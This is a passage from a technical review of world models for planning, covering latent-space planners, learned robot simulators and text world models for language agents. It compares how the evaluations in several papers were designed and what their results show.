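This makes sense only if a smaller distance between encodings means that the dot is closer to the goal. Singh compared the distance between encodings with the actual distance for 7,140 pairs of real positions. The average distance between encodings was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart, and 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart, but it fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. The planner therefore gets almost no indication of which way to go when the goal is distant, and moving away from the goal can even reduce the distance between encodings.

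The network did have the information the planner needed, since a linear probe recovered the dot's position from the encoding with an R² of 0.992. Singh then kept the network fixed and changed only the planner's objective. One replacement measured the distance between positions read by the probe. The other used a small network trained to predict how many steps apart two recorded images were. The table gives the corrected version's results for goals 100 steps away with a limit of 150 steps. The middle column compares the average objective value for pairs of positions in different rooms with the average for pairs equally far apart in the same room.

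| Planner's objective | Cost across the wall ÷ cost within a room | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance between encodings | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% |
| Predicted number of steps | 1.24 | 98% |

The last objective measures straight-line distance less accurately than the second. It works better because the planner has to go through the door, and only this objective penalizes crossing the wall. With it, the planner also reached 98% of the goals 25 steps away, so the long-range disadvantage had disappeared. Because the world model did not change, this is strong evidence that the choice of objective caused most of the corrected version's failures.

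Singh's explanation for why the least accurate version planned best is less certain. Across four versions, including one more early network, long-range success was higher when the distances between encodings better matched the ranking of the true distances. But the image history length, the way the network received actions and the pixel scaling all changed together, and Singh can't say which affected the encodings. Singh also says success falls as one-step accuracy rises, but the measured errors don't fit this exactly, because the original release had the middle error and the lowest success rate.

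Prediction accuracy may matter more once the planner has a good objective. When the objective used decoded positions, the original release's success rate rose from 14% to 70%. When it used the predicted number of steps, the release reached only 34%, even after Singh trained that objective on predicted states as well as real ones. Singh attributes this to the release's less accurate predictions, which drift from the encodings of real images. The most accurate version then planned better than the original release. The least accurate version's 80% came from the old objective, so it isn't a fair comparison with either of these results.

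### Planning with a perfect simulator

If the planner is the problem, even perfect predictions won't help much. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on 16 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. The planner looked five steps ahead and received a series of targets from an expert's demonstration. When the targets were five steps away, planning with the real simulator succeeded 92% of the time. When they were 20 steps away, success fell to 41%, close to the 40% achieved with a learned model.

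The simulator made no prediction errors, so the drop must come from the planner, which selects the actions that bring the arm and objects closest to the target within five steps. Reaching a target 20 steps away may require moving away from it first, for example to get the gripper into position before grasping an object. A five-step rollout then includes the initial increase in distance but ends before the detour brings the arm and objects closer to the target.

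Alrasheed and colleagues also looked for other explanations. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not increase the distance at which it could reliably tell an expert's actions from random ones. With a five-step rollout, this distance was five to ten steps for the image encoders they tried, while the tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. On three tasks where planning always failed, making the search ten times larger did not help either.

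Lengthening the rollout helped. Alrasheed and colleagues compared rollouts of five and 20 steps on eight tasks with targets 20 steps away. They tested the longer rollout both with the same total computation, which meant trying fewer action sequences, and with the original number of sequences.

| Source of predictions | 5 steps | 20 steps, same computation | 20 steps, same number of sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
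| Learned model | 16.9% | 29.4% | 36.9% |
| Real simulator | 3.8% | 46.3% | 55.0% |

With short rollouts, the learned model did better than the perfect simulator. Once the rollouts were long enough to reach the target, the perfect simulator did clearly better. A researcher who tested only short rollouts might have concluded that prediction errors didn't matter on these tasks, when in fact the short rollouts kept the planner from benefiting from better predictions.

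The two rows differ in how the planners measured distance as well as in prediction accuracy. The planner with the real simulator used the true positions of the hand and objects, while the planner with the learned model compared internal states, so we can't attribute the whole gap to prediction error. A cleaner control would use the simulator only to produce the final image and let the learned model's encoder process it, as *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* does. The fall from 92% to 41% doesn't have this problem, because both cases used the same simulator and distance measure.

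Planning can fail because of the search as well as the objective. *IMWM* (2026) replaced learned predictions with the true dynamics while keeping the same objective and amount of search. Success barely improved, and on one task it was lower than with the learned model. *IMWM* traced the remaining failures to the search, which did not find a good action sequence within its limit. Testing with a perfect simulator can therefore show that the predictions aren't the main problem, but finding out whether the objective or the search is responsible takes another experiment, such as changing only the objective or trying more action sequences.

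### When the models are too similar

Cheung and He reported the weakest correlation between one-step error and planning success, −0.010 across 15 versions of LeWorldModel. They produced these versions in three training runs, each of which continued training the released model on PushT for five more passes through the data (epochs) and saved a copy after each. The table gives the averages over the three runs, and its last column covers starting positions that were rare in the training data.

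| Extra epochs | One-step error | Success | Success from rare positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first extra epoch reduced the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 percentage points. Including the starting model changes the correlation from −0.010 to −0.88. Cheung and He don't rely on the stronger correlation, because it comes entirely from that first extra epoch and counts the same starting model three times.

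The near-zero figure also has a weakness, because the later versions are very similar. Between the first and fifth epochs, the error fell only about a quarter as much as it had during the first. If success rose in proportion to the fall in error, it should have risen by about one more percentage point. Cheung and He say that a single evaluation of 50 episodes can't resolve differences smaller than roughly 4 to 7 points. Averaging over seeds helps, but a one-point gain would still be easy to miss. The result is therefore compatible with either no further benefit or a small, steady one.

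To check whether success had already reached its maximum, they looked at the rare starting positions, where there was more room to improve. Success there didn't rise after the first epoch either, but this group contained even fewer episodes, so small gains would again be hard to detect.

Their result on TwoRoom is harder to explain this way. Further training reduced the released model's one-step error by 93%, but success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1, so any benefit to planning must have been small. This result also casts doubt on the apparent short-range pattern in Singh's three versions, where lower error went with greater success. On PushT, however, error fell by 40% and success rose by 4.9 points over all five epochs. Percentage reductions in error therefore can't be converted into expected gains in success without testing the particular task and planner.

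The TwoRoom experiment also shows the value of a matched control. Cheung and He designed an extra training objective to make the model's internal states represent physical quantities better. Training with it reduced the error by 92%, but ordinary training for the same number of epochs reduced it by 93%. Without that comparison, they would have credited the new objective with an improvement that came from training for longer.

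## Judging learned simulators for robots

Developers use learned simulators to choose a robot's actions, to generate training data, and to test policies without a real robot. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys these uses. Most of the simulators it covers generate video. Hou and colleagues argue that a plausible video is of little use for controlling a robot if it doesn't match the robot's actions.

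Each use needs its own test.

| Use | Procedure | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing actions | An agent compares possible actions in the simulator, carries out the best one in the environment, looks at the result and repeats | Increase in task success over the same agent without the simulator |
| Generating training data | A developer trains a policy on generated recordings and runs it in the environment | Success rate compared with a policy trained on real recordings |
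| Estimating how well policies would do | A developer runs the same fixed policies in the simulator and in reality | Agreement on the order of the policies and on their success rates |

### Choosing actions

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested image and video generators in four closed-loop environments. All four are conventional simulations that stand in for the real world.

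- **Active recognition (551 episodes).** An agent moves around a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle.
- **Image-goal navigation (144 episodes).** The agent receives a picture and has to reach the place it shows.
- **Question answering (184 questions).** The agent explores an indoor scene and answers a question about it.
- **Manipulation (200 episodes).** A robot arm carries out four tasks that involve handling objects.

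At each step, an existing policy proposes several plans. The software translates each plan into the generator's input, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or low-level commands. The generator then produces the images each plan should lead to. The agent scores these images, acts on the best plan, and repeats the process from its new observation. In recognition and question answering, the agent can also use the generated images as extra evidence for its answer.

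The main policy was a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Without a generator, it recognised 50.3% of the objects and reached 35.4% of the navigation goals. Every generator improved both results, although the smallest improvement in navigation was one more successful episode.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measured visual quality with two networks trained to predict human preferences, and controllability by comparing the generated images with what the agent would have seen after the same actions. In active recognition, agents tended to succeed more with generators that scored higher on controllability, while better-looking images did not reliably lead to more success.

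They also trained several generators further on recordings of actions and the images that followed, from buildings not used in the tests. In their main comparison, the retrained generators received a 360° panorama, while the released ones received only the front view. The results in the table come from a separate experiment in which the retrained generators also received only the front view.

| Generator | Recognition, released → retrained | Navigation, released → retrained |
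| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| SVD | 57.7% → 57.9% | 40.3% → 38.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% → 59.0% | 36.8% → 41.0% |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 55.4% → 57.2% | 38.9% → 41.0% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 58.3% → 62.3% | 38.2% → 48.6% |

Retraining helped three of the four generators on both tasks. SVD improved clearly only when it also received the panorama, which raised its results to 61.0% and 43.1%. Part of the improvement in the main comparison may therefore come from seeing more of the building.

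These results support the view that a generator's images should accurately show what the agent would see, not just look attractive. They are weaker evidence about controllability itself, because any mistake in an image lowers the controllability score, even if it is unrelated to the action, and retraining also teaches a generator what such buildings look like. The best recognition result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes only text prompts and was not retrained. Varying only the action, as in the intervention tests on Cheetah, would isolate controllability better.

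The agent also did better when it simulated more futures. Its recognition rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when it used retrained SVD an average of 11 times per episode instead of three.

Manipulation improved much less. The best generator raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more episodes out of 200, and none of the released generators helped. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the effects of contact are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

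### Generating training data

A generated video can't train a policy by itself, because it doesn't record which actions the robot took. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) inferred the actions with a network called an inverse dynamics model. They fine-tuned each video generator on recordings from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. They then gave the generator a first frame and an instruction, and used the inverse dynamics model to add actions to the resulting video.

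WorldArena trained a policy called π0.5 on 25 generated recordings for each of two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, and ran it 100 times on each. It also used each generator to control the robot directly, by having the robot carry out the actions inferred from the generator's video. WorldArena calls this "action planning", but the generator doesn't compare alternative plans as a planner would.

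| Generator | Policy trained on its data: bottle | Policy trained on its data: bell | Direct control: bottle | Direct control: bell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |

The same policy succeeded on 77% of bottle runs and 66% of bell runs after training on "real" data, which here means recordings from RoboTwin. Without training on the tasks, it succeeded on 2% and 5%. Generated data gave far lower success rates than real data on the bottle task. For the bell, data from two generators gave slightly higher rates than real data, but 100 runs are too few to tell 71% from 66%.

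Even a tie would not show that generated data can replace real data, because the generators had learned from RoboTwin recordings. A developer who already has real recordings also needs to compare a policy trained on those recordings alone with one trained on the same recordings plus generated ones.

Shang and colleagues compared these results with how good the videos looked. They scored 14 generators on 16 automatic measures, including sharpness, smoothness of motion and agreement with the instruction, and averaged them into a single EWMScore. Its correlation was 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with success after training on generated data, and only 0.360 with success in direct control. People's opinions of a generator's videos are therefore a poor substitute for testing the generator on a robot task.

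The two lower figures are imprecise because the robot tests covered only six generators. Averaging 16 measures may also hide a useful one. In the published tables, image quality alone ranks the six generators much as the trained policies do, with a rank correlation of 0.83 when the two tasks are averaged. But with 16 measures and only six generators, at least one close match could easily arise by chance.

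Some of the measures are also easy to inflate. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *ProWorld* that lowering a video's frame rate can substantially raise WorldArena's motion scores without improving the video. They therefore left EWMScore out of their own results.

### Ranking policies and estimating their success

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. A learned simulator could replace many of these trials if its results matched those from the real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) checks for this match in the policies' rankings, success rates and risks.

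A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In the example below, two simulators each test three policies whose real success rates are known.

| Policy | Reality | Simulator A | Simulator B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The average size of the errors is

error = (1/n) Σᵢ | S_sim(πᵢ) − S_real(πᵢ) |

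where S_sim(πᵢ) and S_real(πᵢ) are the success rates of policy πᵢ in the simulator and in reality, and n is the number of policies. Simulator A ranks all three policies correctly, but its average error is 21.7 percentage points. Simulator B puts the first two in the wrong order, but its average error is only 4.7 points.

Simulator A's Pearson correlation with reality is exactly 1, compared with 0.94 for Simulator B. Simulator A's estimates are always 50 points plus half the real success rate, and such a shift and rescaling don't affect Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the policies, so it doesn't reflect their actual success rates either.

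A developer who only wants to find the best policy could use either simulator. But if a policy must succeed at least 70% of the time to be used, a developer relying on Simulator A would approve all three, including one that fails more often than not in reality. With Simulator B, the developer would correctly approve only the third.

Some ranking mistakes matter more than others, so *WorldEval* (2025) uses a measure that accounts for their size, called mean maximum rank violation. A policy's violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is no such policy. The measure is the average violation across all policies. Simulator B swaps two of the three policies, which are really 10 points apart, so the violations are 10, 10 and 0, and the average is 6.7 points.

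Lee, Agarwal and Suh (2026), in *Beckmann World Models*, give a real example of similar correlations with different errors. They ran seven versions of a policy on PushT for 300 trials each. Each trial's score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the block overlaps its target. They compared their own model with the released version of another, DriftWorld.

| Model | Correlation with true scores | Average error |
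| --- | --- | --- |
| Beckmann World Model | 0.928 | 0.0100 |
| DriftWorld, released version | 0.926 | 0.0203 |

The correlations are almost identical, but DriftWorld's average error is twice as large. Its predicted images had the lower pixel error, so someone choosing by image accuracy would have picked the model with the worse estimates. Both average errors are small, and the difference would matter mainly when comparing policies with very similar scores.

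The better estimates didn't clearly lead to better planning. With the same proposed actions, planning with the Beckmann model scored 0.721, compared with 0.709 for a version of DriftWorld that Lee and colleagues trained themselves. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.047 to 0.071, so either model could be better for choosing actions.

### Grasps that never happened

Learned simulators often make policies look better than they are. Shang and colleagues tested five versions of the policy π0.5 in two learned simulators, Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Success rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in RoboTwin, and success rates in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly, but both simulators consistently overestimated success.

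In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) show one way this happens. They recorded two kinds of robot and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. They then gave each simulator the first image and the recorded actions, and compared its video with the real one. In one fruit-picking example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the simulated gripper lifts it.

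Such mistakes are easy to miss if every test recording shows a success, because a simulator that always predicts success would be right each time. In the recordings made with human operators, about 40% of the attempts fail.

Duan and colleagues scored simulators separately on the positions of the arm and the object, on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the first 30 seconds of recordings from one robot, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. Every simulator they tested scored lower for the object than for the arm, on every robot. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's movement depends on whether and how the gripper touches it.

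A further score checks the outcome of each attempt. GPT-5.5 looks at the real final image and lists facts about it, such as "The banana is on the table". It then checks whether those facts hold in the simulated image. Two cases show why an evaluator needs both kinds of score:

- In a drawer task, the simulated motion closely matched the real one, with a position score of 80.8. But a drawer that was really closed stayed open in the simulation, so the outcome score was 0.
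- In a towel task, the gripper held the yellow towel as it should, for an outcome score of 100. But the arm and towel were in the wrong places, with a position score of 9.7.

People comparing pairs of videos agreed with the automatic scores about 90% of the time. Another check suggests that the outcome score is too lenient, so the published outcome scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers replaced 40 final images with ones from before the change they were testing for, such as a drawer closing. A perfect judge should have rejected nearly all of them, but the average score fell by only 67.9%.

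The length of the test also affects simulators' scores and rankings. Cosmos 3's overall score fell from 54.0 over the first 30 seconds to 26.6 over whole recordings of about two minutes, while the best simulator, GE-Sim 2.0, fell from 73.9 to 63.3. Cosmos 3 ranked second for up to a minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. Developers should therefore test a simulator for as long as the robot's task takes.

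WorldOracle replays fixed actions, so it is an open-loop test. When a policy reacts to the simulated images instead, wrongly showing a successful grasp can distort the results more. After missing a cup, a real robot might try again. In the simulation, the images show the cup in the gripper, so the policy carries it to the tray and the trial counts as a success.

### Training on failures

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent false grasps by training their simulator, ProWorld, on more failures. They took successful recordings from GenieSim, a conventional physics simulator, and replayed each one with the arm slightly off course as the gripper closed and lifted. The physics determined what happened to the object, and if it hardly rose, they kept the replay as an example of a missed grasp. When they later adapted ProWorld to the test robot, such failures made up 10% of the data, and the rest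 came from that robot.

For the closed-loop test, ProWorld received real images only at the start. A fixed policy then used ProWorld's images and predicted joint positions to choose its actions for about 25 rounds, and a vision-language model judged whether the policy had succeeded. The researchers did this for three policies on four tasks and compared the 12 success rates with those from 200 trials on a real robot.

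| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld without failure data | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ProWorld with failure data | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The failure data barely changed the correlations, but it had a larger effect on the success rates themselves. If x is the real success rate and y the simulated one, both in per cent, the best-fitting lines are

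without failure data: y = 0.76x + 18.41

with failure data: y = 0.82x + 10.53

For a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time, the first line gives 34% and the second 27%. For one that succeeds 80% of the time, they give 79% and 76%. The failure data reduced the overestimates for weak policies but made the estimates for strong ones slightly too low. A developer with real results for a few policies could use such a line to correct the estimates for others, if those policies fail in similar ways.

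The correlation of 0.95 is less conclusive than it looks. It combines four tasks, so part of it may arise because ProWorld predicts lower success on harder tasks. A developer usually wants to know which policy is better at one task, and three policies per task are too few to test well whether ProWorld can predict that. The real success rates are also uncertain. If the researchers divided the 200 trials evenly, each rate comes from about 17 trials, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points.

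*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar pattern with four policies on three simulated tasks for two-armed robots, each at two levels of difficulty. The baseline simulator showed failed grasps as completed tasks, and it overestimated success most for policies that seldom succeeded. The new simulator reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Each of the 24 success rates came from about ten attempts, so a single wrong outcome could change a rate by about 10 points.

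### Comparison with a matched policy

A robot's success rate with a world model doesn't show how much the model contributed. In Zhang and colleagues' manipulation tests, two policies using the same retrained version of SVD reached similar success rates.

| Policy | Without SVD | With SVD | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% | 2.0 points |
| 3D diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% | 20.7 points |

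Only the results without SVD reveal that it helped the weaker policy a lot and the stronger one hardly at all.

In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) found this kind of comparison to be rare among the 160 benchmarks they examined. They call for a test that compares a policy that goes straight from observations to actions with one that predicts before it acts, using the same tasks in a closed loop. Most benchmarks do only half of this. Video benchmarks never carry out the predicted actions, and robot benchmarks usually accept any policy without comparing the two kinds. Only four of the 160, including World-in-World and WorldArena, turn predictions into actions and score the result.

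The survey lists 11 benchmarks as making the comparison explicitly. That number seems too high, because the survey's tables classify at least five of them as open-loop tests, which can't show that a robot acts better.

The two policies should also have the same training data, observations and computation. WorldArena's direct-control results don't meet this standard. π0.5 scored 77% at adjusting the bottle and the video generators scored at most 20%, but the systems differ in so many ways that the gap doesn't show whether prediction helps. World-in-World comes closer because it adds a generator to an unchanged policy, but the agent with the generator still uses more computation and sometimes sees a panorama. A stricter control would give the agent the same view, the same proposed plans and the same computation for choosing among them, but no generated images.

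Jena and colleagues also want researchers to report the gain for each ability separately, because prediction should help most when objects are hidden or a task takes many steps. In World-in-World, with the vision-language model as the policy, the best generator in the main comparison added 14.5 points in recognition and 11.1 in navigation, but only 2.0 in manipulation.

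## Checking whether better prediction helps language agents

Language agents are language models that act in an environment over many steps. An agent might type a terminal command, search a shop's website or open a drawer in a text game, and the environment replies with text. Another language model, or the same one, can learn to predict that reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call such a predictor a text world model and define it as

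ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state the agent sees, aₜ is a possible action, and ŝₜ₊₁ is a text description of the predicted next state. Given a kitchen with a closed fridge and the action "open fridge 1", the model might write that the fridge is open and contains a cup. It can predict the whole next observation or only the change. The second option suits websites, where a page may run to thousands of tokens and a click usually alters only a few elements.

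The predictions have three main uses. Developers can train an agent to make them, hoping it will then act better. An agent can predict the result of an action before taking it. The model can also serve as a practice environment, writing the replies to an agent's actions.

### Simulating five text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether text world models predict accurately and stay consistent over a rollout, how they respond to more data and unfamiliar conditions, and whether they help agents. The researchers trained two small language models on recorded interactions, most of them by GPT-4o. The table shows the results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, next to the best result from a larger model that saw only three examples.

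| Environment | Best with three examples | After training | Consistency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% | – |

The percentages count only predictions that match the real reply exactly. This understates accuracy on TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state. The task was easier in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld because the world model received a full description of the starting state, including objects the agent couldn't see yet. The 99.9% therefore shows that the model can apply the rules of a house whose contents it already knows, but doesn't show whether it can guess what is in a closed cupboard.

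To compute the consistency ratio, researchers have an agent do a task inside the world model, then replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly. On WebShop, the ratio is low mainly because the model can't reproduce the shop's varied search results. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the rollout started from real search results.

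The ratio compares only totals, so a value near 1 doesn't mean that the same runs succeed, and the ratio can even exceed 1. Comparing success inside the model with success in the replay reveals more. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the world model, but only 69% of those runs worked when replayed, as with the simulated grasps that never happened on a real robot.

GPT-4o-mini also behaves differently from GPT-4o, whose actions made up the training data. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the same amount of training data came from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone, but the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

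### Where the simulation helped

The look-ahead test used WebShop, where a purchase ends the task. Before buying, the agent used the world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if the predicted outcome was failure. Every agent did better, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4o rose from 29.4% to 34.9% with up to ten checks. GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but reached only 25.6% with up to 50. Stronger agents gained less, with GPT-5 improving by at most 2.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by at most 4.

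These gains may not come from simulating the shop. The world model also learned to predict the success signal from 70,000 recorded shopping sessions, which could have taught it what the benchmark counts as a correct purchase. A useful control would be a classifier trained on the same sessions to judge purchases but not to predict pages.

Agents trained on 1,000 successful runs inside the world model did about as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. But like the robot video generators, the model had learned from real runs (40,000 in ScienceWorld and 70,000 in WebShop), so it would reduce the need for real runs only if it could supply data for many later agents or tasks.

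The third use was a warm-up, in which the researchers trained an agent to predict observations before training it to imitate recorded actions and then applying reinforcement learning. The conference version of *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15% gain on ScienceWorld. The comparison agent skipped the prediction stage, so it also had less training overall. The gain could therefore come from practice at prediction or from the additional training.

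### Training on the wrong observations

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. It examined a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) that rewards a language model when its predicted observation is close in meaning to the real one. The original paper reports that adding the method to ordinary training on task success raised results by 6.9 points on ALFWorld.

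Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 recorded steps under three conditions:

- **True observations.** The model earns a reward if its prediction is close to what really happened.
- **Mismatched observations.** The model earns a reward if its prediction is close to a real observation from a different step. After "open fridge 1", the target might be the text that followed "go to cabinet 4" in another game.
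- **Random rewards.** A coin toss decides the reward, whatever the model predicts.

If agents improve because they learn what their actions do, the second condition should remove most of the improvement. The table gives the results on ALFWorld when the prompt lists the available actions. A failed action is one that the environment did not carry out.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success on first attempt | Success in at least one of 64 attempts | Failed actions |
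| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 63.28% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 19.35% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.27% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 19.50% |

Training on mismatched observations instead of true ones lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8 percentage points but first-attempt success by only 2.75 points. The model trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained model, yet it achieved 89% of the gain in first-attempt success that came from training on true observations. Even training with random rewards produced 73% of that gain.

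When the prompt didn't list the available actions, training on true observations seemed to lower first-attempt success. The rate was 9.0%, compared with 14.5% after training on mismatched observations and 14.3% after training with random rewards. When the prompt did list the actions, a second training method, in which the model imitates a teacher that has seen the next observation, gave a result similar to the first method's, with true observations adding 2.6 points. ScienceWorld showed the same pattern, but first-attempt success there never exceeded 1.7%, so it adds little evidence.

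### What else the training could teach

One possible answer is that practising prediction may improve the format of the model's output in the task. Both the prediction exercise and the task require the model to reason inside one pair of tags and put its answer inside another. The last column of the table shows that nearly two thirds of the model's actions failed before training, even though the prompt listed valid ones. All three kinds of training cut this to a fifth or less.

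The trained models also spent a smaller share of steps repeating a cycle, down from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3%. In their reasoning, they more often mentioned objects they had seen, and they seemed to compare alternative actions more often. The evidence for revised actions is weaker, because an independent review confirmed only 40 of 60 cases that an automatic judge had labelled that way.

Training on true observations taught the model about its environment. At 710 decision points, it favoured the true next observation over a mismatched one by a factor about 10,000 times larger than the model trained on mismatched observations did. But after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions, so this knowledge had little effect on behaviour. Similarly, probes of the Blocksworld planners found valid actions that the planners' outputs ranked badly.

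The 2.75-point difference is only a rough measure of the value of correct observations, because mismatched observations still come from ALFWorld and may teach its vocabulary and the form of its replies. Che and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among a model's predictions for the same step, which kept the scores but broke their link to the predictions. With true observations, this lowered first-attempt success by 8.9 points. Depending on the control, correct feedback could account for roughly 3 to 9 of the 26 points gained. Differences of this size are also hard to separate from chance, since the original method's success rate varied by about 2 points between training runs.

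The audit doesn't directly test the reported 6.9-point gain, because that came from combining prediction with training on task success. The audit also used a small model whose actions often failed at first. A stronger agent would have less to gain from better formatting, so correct predictions might account for more of its improvement. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's Cube study in which training on correct states made those states easier to read with probes, and better probe scores were associated with larger gains from later training.

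### Using predictions to compare actions

In the audit, nothing required the agent to use its predictions when choosing an action. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, built that step into training. Their method, WM-PPO, extends PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that trains a policy together with a critic. The critic estimates the chance that the current policy will finish the task from a given state. WM-PPO adds a separate world model and works as follows:

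1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the observation that would follow each one.
3. The critic scores each predicted state: q̂(a) = V(ŝ′(a)), where ŝ′(a) is the predicted state after action a and V is the critic's estimate.
4. Training makes the action with the highest score more likely. The average score also serves as an extra target for the critic.

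Suppose the agent is holding a cold mug and has to put a hot one in a cabinet. The world model may correctly predict the results of both "heat mug" and "put mug in cabinet", but the agent can learn only from the critic's scores that heating the mug brings it closer to success. To reduce the effect of bad scores, WM-PPO tries alternative actions in the real environment and gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have recently proved correct.

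Before training with this method, Gao and colleagues tested look-ahead with a fixed policy and critic on 274 ALFWorld games. The agent always chose among four proposed actions, and only the source of the next state changed.

| How the agent chose | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Most common of the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic's score, untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's score, trained world model | 66.4% |
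| Critic's score, real next state | 70.4% |

Better predictions led to better choices here. The trained model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Some of the remaining gap arises because the world model predicts the observation but not the updated list of available actions. When the researchers combined the real observation with the old list, success was 65.3%, no better than with the model's predictions. Rough guesses about hidden objects may therefore be good enough for this purpose.

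#### Results and ablations

After training, the policy acts without the world model or the critic. The next table shows the results of removing or replacing parts of the method. All versions started from the same partly trained agent.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with about 40% more real steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Alternative real actions, no world model | 78.5% | 40.8% |
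| Action scores learned directly, no predicted observations | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| World model not updated during training (one run) | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Policy also trained to predict observations (one run) | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| WM-PPO without the extra target for the critic | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO beat PPO by 24.0 points on ALFWorld and 13.6 on ScienceWorld with a similar number of real steps. But WM-PPO also tries alternative actions in the real environment, and the third row shows that this helps even without a world model. That row and WM-PPO without the extra critic target differ only in the use of predicted results, so comparing them is the fairest test of the world model. In that comparison, the world model adds about 10 points on ALFWorld and 6 on ScienceWorld.

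It is less clear that the agent needs predicted observations. When a network learned each action's score directly from past results, success was 4.0 and 1.1 points lower than in the matching versions of WM-PPO. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Much of the benefit may come from comparing actions the agent didn't take, regardless of the method used to compare them.

The version with a frozen world model is the best evidence that accuracy matters during training. In ScienceWorld, the frozen model's predictions got worse as the policy reached new states. Late in training, when its predictions strongly favored one action, that action led to the better real outcome in 53% to 64% of the cases where outcomes differed, compared with 88% to 93% for the updated model. But this version had only one training run in each environment, and none of the versions used mismatched observations.

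The ablations and the audit are compatible. Training the policy to predict observations helped on ALFWorld but not ScienceWorld, while using predictions to score alternative actions helped on both. An agent seems to need some step that turns an accurate prediction into a preference between actions.

### Knowing an environment and succeeding in it

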